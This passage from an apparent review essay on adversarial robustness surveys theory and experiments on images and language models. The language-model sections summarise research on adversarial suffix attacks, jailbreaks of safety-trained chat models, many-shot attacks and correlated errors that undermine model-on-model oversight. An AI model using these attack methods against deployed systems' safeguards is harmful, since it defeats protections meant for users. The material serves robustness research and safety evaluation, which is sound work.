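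*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The gap is therefore large only when $d$ is large. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) points out that in three dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a typical length of 0.17, less than the 0.23 that an attacker needs when the error rate in that noise is 1%. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times the length of the attack.

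A linear classifier can also be fragile even if it makes no errors on ordinary pictures. The 2015 paper illustrates this with pictures that show either one vertical or one horizontal line. The whole picture is brighter by $a$ if the line is vertical and darker by $a$ if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can get every picture right by adding up the pixels, but an attacker can flip its answer by changing every pixel by $a$, which can be arbitrarily small. No linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust. A quadratic classifier, which can also multiply pairs of pixels, can detect the line's direction, so an attacker has to alter the line visibly to fool it.

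Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for their task. If so, larger models should have an advantage because they can represent the more robust rule. But training a flexible model for accuracy does not favor that rule when the brightness rule is just as accurate.

### Curved boundaries and partly random attacks

The decision boundaries of neural networks are curved, so the linear formula needn't apply to them. In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ survives if the boundaries between pairs of classes curve little enough near the picture. They also studied attackers who are partly random. Such an attacker receives $m$ randomly chosen directions and may search freely among all combinations of them. If $r$ is the length of the best unrestricted attack, this attacker needs a perturbation of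 length about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r$$

The case $m=1$ is a random perturbation, and $m=d$ is the ordinary attack. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest successful perturbation in the full space. If the shortest has length 0.23, the restricted attacker needs 2.3, well below the 6.1 that a budget of 4/255 allows.

The formula held closely in tests on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with 1,000 pictures each and $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.04 times the predicted lengths. The team also limited the attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and still made a network misclassify a picture without visibly changing it.

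The evidence for a single random direction is less direct, because the curvature condition becomes stricter as $m$ falls and the smallest $m$ measured was a hundredth of $d$. The team also couldn't compute the curvature in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of image space, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

### Errors in noise put a limit on robustness

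Ford and colleagues used a theorem that assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. It comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how a region grows when one adds all the points near it. Let $A$ be any set that a standard normal sample hits with probability $\Phi(a)$. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states that the sample then lies within distance $t$ of $A$ with probability at least $\Phi(a+t)$. A region with a flat edge grows by exactly this much, which is the least possible for a region with the same probability.

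To apply this to a classifier, start from a correctly classified picture $x_0$ and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and let $A$ be the set of all inputs on which it is wrong. With distances measured in units of $\sigma$, the inequality implies that a noisy copy lies within distance $t$ of an error with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + t/\sigma)$. This probability reaches one half at $t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So if $\mu$ is below one half,

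$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If $\mu$ is one half or more, the median distance is zero. The right-hand side is the distance from the linear derivation. So for a given error rate in noise, a classifier with a flat boundary is the most robust, since it keeps the nearest error as far as possible from a typical noisy picture.

The theorem applies to Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, and it assumes that the noise doesn't change the correct label. It concerns the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error and implies nothing about the distance from the clean picture. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 38.96 of the clean picture $x_0$ and wrong about everything beyond it. With $\sigma=0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside this sphere. The typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem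 requires, but the clean picture is nearly 39 from one. Such a classifier would be very odd, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

For clean pictures, the evidence therefore comes from measurements. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained on ordinary, noisy or adversarially perturbed pictures. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. When the researchers measured distances from noisy copies instead, all five networks were already close to the theorem's limit. Developers would therefore have to reduce the error rate in noise to move errors further from the noisy pictures.

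Individual images can still differ a lot from the prediction. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which implies a distance of 0.246 if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong class succeeded at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

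### What the limit implies for larger models

Suppose a larger model misclassifies 20% of noisy pictures at $\sigma=0.1$ and a smaller one 40%. The large networks in the earlier surveys improved by about this much on corrupted pictures. The theorem's limit is 0.025 for the smaller model and 0.084 for the larger one, which is more than three times as long but still tiny. With a perturbation of length 0.084, an attacker can change 461 of the 150,528 colour values by one level each, compared with about 42 for the smaller model. The usual test at 4/255 allows perturbations more than 70 times as long as 0.084, and even a test at one level allows ones 18 times as long. Both models would score close to zero, which is the floor effect described earlier.

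These figures are calculated as if every picture were equally hard, but real pictures vary in difficulty. The theorem applies to one picture at a time. If a model fails on every noisy copy of 40% of its pictures and on almost no noisy copies of the rest, its average error is 40%, but the theorem hardly limits its robustness on the other 60%. Such easy pictures may explain some of the accuracy that large networks kept under a one-level attack.

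The theorem is also one-sided. A model with errors in noise must have errors nearby, but a model with no errors in noise might still have them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly points out that accounts based on isoperimetry trace adversarial perturbations to ordinary test errors. It uses only the geometry of the problem to derive limits that hold even for classifiers with no test errors.

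The limit covers only Gaussian noise, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that adversarial training can make models worse on other random changes. In a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it from about 85% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, produced the opposite trade-off without changing the size of the network. They added a term to the training loss that controls how strongly each internal unit favours one class over the others. When they discouraged this preference in a ResNet-18, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 kinds of corruption, but these networks became easier to attack with gradients.

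A model can do very well on one distribution of random changes without becoming robust to small changes in general. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, and it scored 57% under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C when they added the noise directly. It scored 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same kind of noise but are also JPEG-compressed. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

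### Predictive but fragile features

The geometric argument leaves open why training puts the boundary so close to the pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

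$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Training for accuracy rewards both kinds equally.

A numerical example shows how much damage such a feature can do. Suppose that only two directions in the space of pictures carry information about the class. Along the first, the classes are centred at $+10$ and $-10$ with a standard deviation of 10. Along the second, they are centred at $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only the first direction is 84.1% accurate, and a typical picture lies 10 units from its boundary. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.1 and 20. It reaches 98.7%, and Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ lowers this only to 95.2%.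 But because nearly all the weight is on the second direction, a typical picture lies 0.25 from the boundary. An attacker who can move each picture an L2 distance of up to 0.5 reduces accuracy to 1.3%.

More training pictures of the same kind would only help a learner estimate the weights 0.1 and 20 more precisely. The classifier is fragile because it is as accurate as possible. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general version of this model with two normal distributions, and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between how the attacker measures distance and how the data vary.

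They tested whether real pictures contain such features by training networks on pictures with wrong labels:

1. They took a training picture, say of a cat, and chose another class as its target, say dog.
2. They used a standard network to find a tiny perturbation that made this network answer "dog". People would still see a cat.
3. They labelled the picture "dog", did the same for the whole training set, and trained a new network on the result.
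4. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In a second version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so every cat was labelled a dog, for instance. A network that learned the visible shapes from these pictures would call real cats dogs and score below chance. The network trained on them scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 64.4% and 96.6%. The tiny perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and help to classify them.

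The team also built a training set from the internal features of an adversarially trained network. Starting from an unrelated picture, they adjusted the pixels until the network's features matched those of an original training picture. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was substantially robust to attacks. The same procedure with a standard network's features produced a network with good accuracy but almost no robustness. So ordinary training can produce a robust network if the data contain mainly robust features.

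If this account is right, there is no reason to expect scale alone to remove the fragile features that predict labels throughout the training data, though it may remove others. For example, a pattern produced by one photo-sharing site's processing would predict labels well within ImageNet but less well in a collection from many sources, so a model trained on the broader collection would rely on it less. That would improve accuracy under natural shifts but leave intact any fragile pattern common to all the sources. Ilyas and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments used networks of ordinary size, but it fits the uneven results for large undefended models.

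The account is probably incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues themselves write that adversarial perturbations may have other causes, and they cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The distinction matters for predictions about scale because blind spots that arise by chance might become rarer with more data or parameters, while fragile features would remain as long as they help accuracy.

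### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect that larger models could be more robust. It studies a model's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of L2 change in the input. If the output has to move by at least 1 before the answer flips, and the Lipschitz constant is $L$, then no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can flip the answer. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness.

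They proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions closely enough must satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

$L$ can stay small only if $p$ is at least about $nd$. Fitting the examples takes only about $n$ parameters, so a smooth fit takes about $d$ times as many.

In outline, the proof fixes one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and supposes that the labels are random, $+1$ or $-1$. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it can't take both values often. It takes one of them with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, and the chance that it fits all $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model class with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of about $e^{p}$ functions. Some function in it can fit the labels only if $p$ is at least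 about $nd/L^2$, which means that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The law concerns a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average slope, so a model doesn't need extra parameters to be smooth on average.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, which must not be too large. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions stay close to their average over the data, or from a mixture of such distributions. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise.

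Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021. They base this on 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each, and assume that the effective dimension, the number of directions in which natural pictures vary, is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks are too small, but call the discussion "highly speculative".

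The estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite work that puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, which makes $nd$ only 560 million, and the networks of 2021 already had that many parameters. They doubt that such estimates carry over directly, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The law agreed more closely with earlier experiments on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it gives an estimate of 1 million to 10 million parameters. In those experiments, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million.

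The law is also hard to apply to today's large models. The bound depends on the number of parameters per training example, and developers increase both parameters and examples. ResNet-50 has about 20 parameters for each ImageNet training image, while ViT-22B has about 5 for each of its 4 billion. With an effective dimension of 2,000, a smooth fit to those 4 billion images would need about 8 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as ViT-22B has. But ViT-22B went through its data only about three times, so it may not fit the images closely enough for the law to apply. In that case, the law does not rule out that the model is smooth, but it gives no reason to expect so.

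Later work has extended the law to other data and losses. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters, though it matters only when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. Das and colleagues have extended results of this type from squared error to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes four more assumptions and covers, among other cases, dependent training examples and models with several outputs.

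These results all give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. They show that a model with too few parameters can't be both smooth and closely fitted to noisy data, but not that a larger model will be smooth. This is consistent with the attack evaluations. Adversarial training rewards smoothness, and size helped adversarially trained networks more reliably than undefended ones.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

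A model can be nearly perfect on random changes and still fail on every attack, so some researchers have proposed measures in between. Let $p(x)$ be the share of allowed changes to a picture $x$ that make the model fail. Average-case risk is then the mean of $p(x)$ across pictures, and worst-case risk is the share of pictures with $p(x)$ above zero. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) similarly describes adversarial robustness as a question of whether the probability of a correct answer falls below one.

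*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 proposal by Rice and colleagues to raise the loss under each change to a power $q$, average over changes and take the $q$-th root. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this gives $p(x)^{1/q}$, where $p(x)$ is the share of changes that cause an error. For a picture with one bad change in a thousand, the result is 0.001 at $q=1$, about 0.03 at $q=2$ and 0.5 at $q=10$. It approaches 1 as $q$ grows, so the measure moves smoothly from the average to the worst case. But it is hard to compute during training, and $q$ has no clear meaning for a user. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the second objection.

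Robey and colleagues instead propose a tolerance $\rho$, counting a model as robust on a picture if it fails on at most a share $\rho$ of the changes. At $\rho = 0.01$, a model that fails on one change in a thousand still counts as robust on that picture. They also developed a training method that penalises the worst few per cent of randomly sampled changes. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

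| Training | Ordinary pictures | Random changes | At least 99% of changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistic | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The probabilistic method let the model withstand at least 99% of changes on a larger share of pictures, more than nine percentage points above standard training. Ordinary accuracy barely fell, but the method gave no protection against the attack.

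The linear calculation explains why. In 150,528 dimensions, 99% of changes drawn at random from those with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 move the picture less than 0.003 towards a flat boundary, and all but one in a million move it less than about 0.006. To withstand *every* such change, a classifier must keep the picture 0.5 from the boundary, about 80 times as far as if it may fail on one in a million. Robey and colleagues prove a version of this for two normally distributed classes. They show that the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed tolerance above zero, where the tolerance is the share of changes on which the classifier may fail, but does not shrink when the tolerance is exactly zero.

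In high dimensions, tolerating even a tiny share of failures makes the measure behave much like an average. Scale would therefore probably improve it about as much as it improves accuracy in noise, though Robey and colleagues tested only small images and did not vary model size. Fawzi and colleagues' partly random attacker gives a more gradual transition between random and chosen perturbations, because the length of the attack shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of directions available to the attacker, $m$, grows. Testing large models against attackers with different values of $m$ would show how much optimisation it takes to cancel the gains from scale.

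## Whether language models show the same contrast

Most of the evidence about scale and robustness comes from image models. Language models, which predict the next token of a text, have grown even larger, and people give them far more varied inputs. But text has no pixels that an attacker can change slightly, and much of what language models write has no clear correct label like "lighthouse". The image results may therefore not carry over, and some are hard even to state for text.

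### Questions about unfamiliar texts

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is a survey much like that of Taori and colleagues. Its reference dataset is SQuAD, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and on 15 other datasets, from sources including Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, medical articles, film plots and English exams from China. They scored each model by F1, which measures how much the words of its answers overlap with those of the reference answers.

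Almost every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. On logit axes, the fully fine-tuned models fell close to a single line, so a model's SQuAD score predicted its average score on the others, whatever its architecture. Models trained with two methods meant to increase robustness stayed on the line. To isolate the effect of size, the team compared fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, two families of language models that each come in several sizes. Effective robustness, the score beyond what the line predicts, did not correlate strongly with the number of parameters.

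The models above the line had learned the task from their prompts, which contained the passage, the question and sometimes a few worked examples. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best of these by more than ten points on SQuAD but did only about as well on the other datasets. As with CLIP, fine-tuning improved performance on the original dataset (here SQuAD) but reduced effective robustness. Both changes appeared when the team fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16.

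One result did look like an effect of size. Among models fine-tuned on only a few examples to write out their answers, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo were the most robust, and they were also the only ones with more than a billion parameters. But both are GPT-style models, the comparison included no other architecture at that size, and different architectures had been trained on different collections of text. Awadalla and colleagues therefore did not attribute the gain to size. On SearchQA, a dataset of quiz-show questions, prompting gave extra robustness only in two of the larger models, GPT-J and OPT-175B. This also hints at an effect of size, but the same objections apply.

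*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) confirms that natural shift still matters, though it provides little evidence about the effect of model size. Seegmiller and Preum took a million real queries sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 and sorted them by date, type of user and place. For each of 192 combinations, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on queries from the group under test and the other on queries from a different group, such as earlier months or another city. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered new queries from the test group better. The copy trained on the other group lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were different types of user.

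The 73% "performance drop" in the abstract is the share of contests lost. Two equally good models would each lose at most half. The figure doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were, so a small but consistent difference could produce it. The study used three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, because the team chose to use its compute on more kinds of shift. Only two belong to the same family, which is too few to show a trend with size.

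Rewording a question is a milder natural change. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) put each of several thousand questions to 32 models in 15 wordings taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams and websites. The models, from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, dated from 2020 to 2023. Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions, were more likely to stay right, or stay wrong, when the wording changed. Some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive to wording.

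Under natural shift, language models follow the same pattern as image models, as far as researchers have tested. Larger models do better on unfamiliar texts mostly because they do better in general. However, the best controlled evidence dates from 2022 and does not show how effective robustness behaves in the far larger models of 2026. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes large language models as fairly resilient to mild shifts but prone to abrupt failure under severe ones, such as a change of language or highly specialised jargon.

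### What counts as a small change to a text

An attacker can change a pixel's red value from 120 to 121, but can't make a similarly small change to a token in text. The gradient still indicates which way to move, but the attacker has to switch to another token, where the loss may differ from what the gradient predicts. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes automated search so inefficient that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than algorithms do. For image classifiers, algorithms found the worst cases and outperformed people. A failed attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness in text than in images.

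The right attack budget for text is also unclear. For images, researchers agree on a norm of 4/255 as an imperfect stand-in for "the picture still shows the same thing". The number of changed words, or any similar count, can't play that role for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph can preserve it. Researchers can agree on a budget for a narrow task. For example, if an attacker may only add ten tokens to the end of a spam email, the email is still spam. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attacker can choose from about 10^47 endings. But a reader would notice ten odd tokens, whereas nobody notices a typical image attack, so the two budgets are comparable only in that both leave the right answer unchanged.

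### Text classifiers of increasing size

Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, used this ten-token budget to test whether size alone protects language models. The Pythia models they used share an architecture and a training set and differ mainly in size. The researchers fine-tuned each model on four tasks with clear answers: whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. They then attacked each model and recorded how often it failed.

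Howe and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was "weak & noisy". They took several saved copies of the same model from the last 3% of its pretraining, fine-tuned each one and attacked it. The differences in robustness between such copies, or between fine-tuning runs with different random starting points, could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. They suggest that training can settle on many solutions that do equally well on ordinary text, and that only some of these also withstand attacks. Small models varied less, probably because the attacks already succeeded against them nearly every time.

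The later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covers Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. It adds two classification tasks, in which the model judges how helpful or harmless a response is. The researchers measured the attack success rate and set a different attack strength for each task to keep the rate away from 0% and 100%, so the test had no floor effect like the one in many image studies.

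The effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews and on harmlessness but not on spam. Even the smallest Pythia model had classified at least 98% of emails correctly before the attack, so high accuracy on ordinary inputs gave little protection.

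The drop on film reviews is much larger than any in the undefended image networks, but it was measured under one attack of fixed strength. In both families, attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to reach a given failure rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. The Instagram image networks also resisted a short search and failed under a longer one, but the advantage of larger Pythia models persists at each search length, which makes it a real if modest gain.

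One of the attacks involved no optimisation at all. It added ten random tokens and tried again with new ones until the model failed or the attempts ran out. If a share $p$ of random endings makes the model fail on a given text, $n$ attempts succeed with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$, a single attempt succeeds once in a thousand times, while at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Repetition alone therefore takes the attacker part of the way from the average case to the worst case. A model that handles random changes better is harder for this attacker to break, but the attacker can make up the difference with more attempts. Model size was an unreliable defence against this attacker, as it was against the attacks that search.

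The older studies that *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reviews also have mixed results. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found a weak link between model size and resistance to people who tried to provoke harmful answers, but they compared only three sizes. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that attacks that fill a long prompt with examples often worked better on larger models. Those attacks exploit models' ability to learn from a prompt, which also helps put them above the line in question answering.

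These results support a weaker form of the contrast's second half. Size alone does not reliably protect a language model from adversarial inputs, though it sometimes helps more than it did for image models. The controlled tests stop at 14 billion parameters and use narrow tasks.

### Failures that a policy defines

Many attacks on chatbots, called jailbreaks, aim to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. What counts as a failure therefore depends on the developer's policy, whereas the correct label for a photo of a cat doesn't depend on who built the classifier. For example, two companies may disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a particular chemistry question.

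According to Rando and colleagues, this also removes the reason for a budget. An image attacker has to stay close to the original because the right answer depends on the picture. When a model should never produce harmful instructions, there is no original input to stay close to, so an attacker may use any text. Measurement is also less certain. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be testing a different model under the same name.

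*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* includes one such experiment, in which the researchers sent harmful requests to Qwen2.5 chat models and counted only those that a model refused before the attack. Attack success fell steadily as the models grew, a much cleaner trend than in the classifiers. But the result concerns defended models, since these had already undergone safety training, and the researchers believe that larger models learn more from each example of that training.

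A jailbreak test needs a model that refuses some requests, and models learn to refuse consistently mainly through refusal training. So jailbreak tests have no clear counterpart to the undefended models in the image studies, whose robustness was nearly flat with size. A trend in jailbreak success across a company's models reflects both scale and the company's safety work, which may have improved over the same years.

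### Errors on questions that people find easy

On human-like errors, the third part of the contrast, Zhou and colleagues asked whether models fail where people would expect them to. Their five benchmarks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed and used the answers to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each one. The estimate was 18% for unscrambling a three-letter word and 97% for a sixteen-letter word.

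All the models did worse as questions became harder for people, so human difficulty helps predict where a model will fail. But the larger models improved mostly on hard questions and kept making mistakes on easy ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo at medium and high difficulty, but not clearly on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

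When early models failed, they often gave no usable answer, while larger and more heavily trained models gave plausible wrong answers. In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they could recognise as hard.

Zhou and colleagues compute each model's difficulty concordance, which is highest when the model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty for humans and everything wrong beyond it. Models with additional training to follow instructions scored lower than the raw versions did.

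Difficulty concordance compares a model's results with people's collective expectations of difficulty, whereas error consistency compares two observers' results question by question. Suppose a model answers the easiest 50 of 100 questions correctly and fails the rest, so its concordance is perfect. One person fails only the hardest 20 questions, and another fails 20 questions, ten of which are among the easiest 50. The model's error consistency is 0.4 with the first person and 0 with the second.

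The study is also dated, because its newest models are from 2023 and it excludes systems that use tools or extended reasoning, which now handle long additions and many of the other tasks far better. It is still useful evidence that accuracy can rise for years without removing the mistakes that surprise people most.

### Errors that models share with one another

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to multiple-choice questions. The original measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives and how confident a model is. Theirs, called CAPA, takes the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ that two models assign to each option $o$. Observed agreement is the probability that the two would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

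$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

CAPA combines observed and chance agreement in the same way as error consistency does. For example, two models might assign probability 1 to each of their answers, get the same 50 of 100 four-option questions right, and choose different wrong options on the other 50. Their error consistency is 1, because they are right and wrong on the same questions. Their CAPA is only 0.25, because observed agreement is 0.5 and chance agreement is 0.33. The two measures are equal when each question has two options and the models assign probability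 1 to their answers.

The team applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the finding with a different measure. Across 2,485 pairs of models, pairs of more accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs from the same company did so about two percentage points more often than other pairs.

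Goel and colleagues are concerned that when developers use one language model to check another, the checker will miss any errors the two share. Their result is little evidence about people, because CAPA compares models only with each other, and two models can share errors that hardly anyone makes. The study also orders the models by accuracy, not by parameters or data, so we can't attribute the convergence to any one part of scale.

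### Wrong answers compared with people's

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option exam questions, for which they had records of how many students chose each option. When the smallest model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 51% of the time. Larger models did so up to 59% of the time, compared with a third for a random choice among the three wrong options.

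Models of every size tend to favor the same wrong options as students, and increasing the number of parameters more than a hundredfold raised this tendency by at most eight points. Even that rise is uncertain, because the comparison covers only the questions a model gets wrong, and larger models get fewer wrong. Qwen missed 1,781 questions with 0.5 billion parameters and 1,078 with 3 billion. The questions that larger models still miss may have a more tempting wrong answer.

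The team also compared the probabilities that models gave to the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 when the models chose a letter. Qwen's was 0.34 with 7 billion parameters and 0.35 with 72 billion. When the models scored the full text of each option separately, the correlations were lower, between 0.13 and 0.18, but rose with model size in both families.

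Another approach compares which questions are hard for people and for models. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) estimates each question's difficulty separately from people's answers and from models' answers, then correlates the two sets of estimates. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), the 2024 study found significant mismatches, and smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones.

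Other studies find shared weaknesses without measuring the effect of size. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems. People and models both did well when the soup in a problem got warmer, but poorly when it was on the table and the right answer was "colder". The researchers considered whether some participants had used language models to answer, which would inflate the resemblance. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that reasoning models and people made a similar mix of errors, though order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models.

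None of these measures is error consistency, the measure that researchers use for images. The student data show which wrong option was popular, but not whether a particular student and a particular model missed the same questions. Computing error consistency would require each student's answers. Even then, a model that is right on 95% of the questions could score at most 0.15 against a student who is right on 60.5%, the students' average, even if the student also missed every question the model missed. Testing this part of the contrast in text would therefore require questions that large models still miss about as often as people do, answered by the same people throughout and by models that differ only in size.
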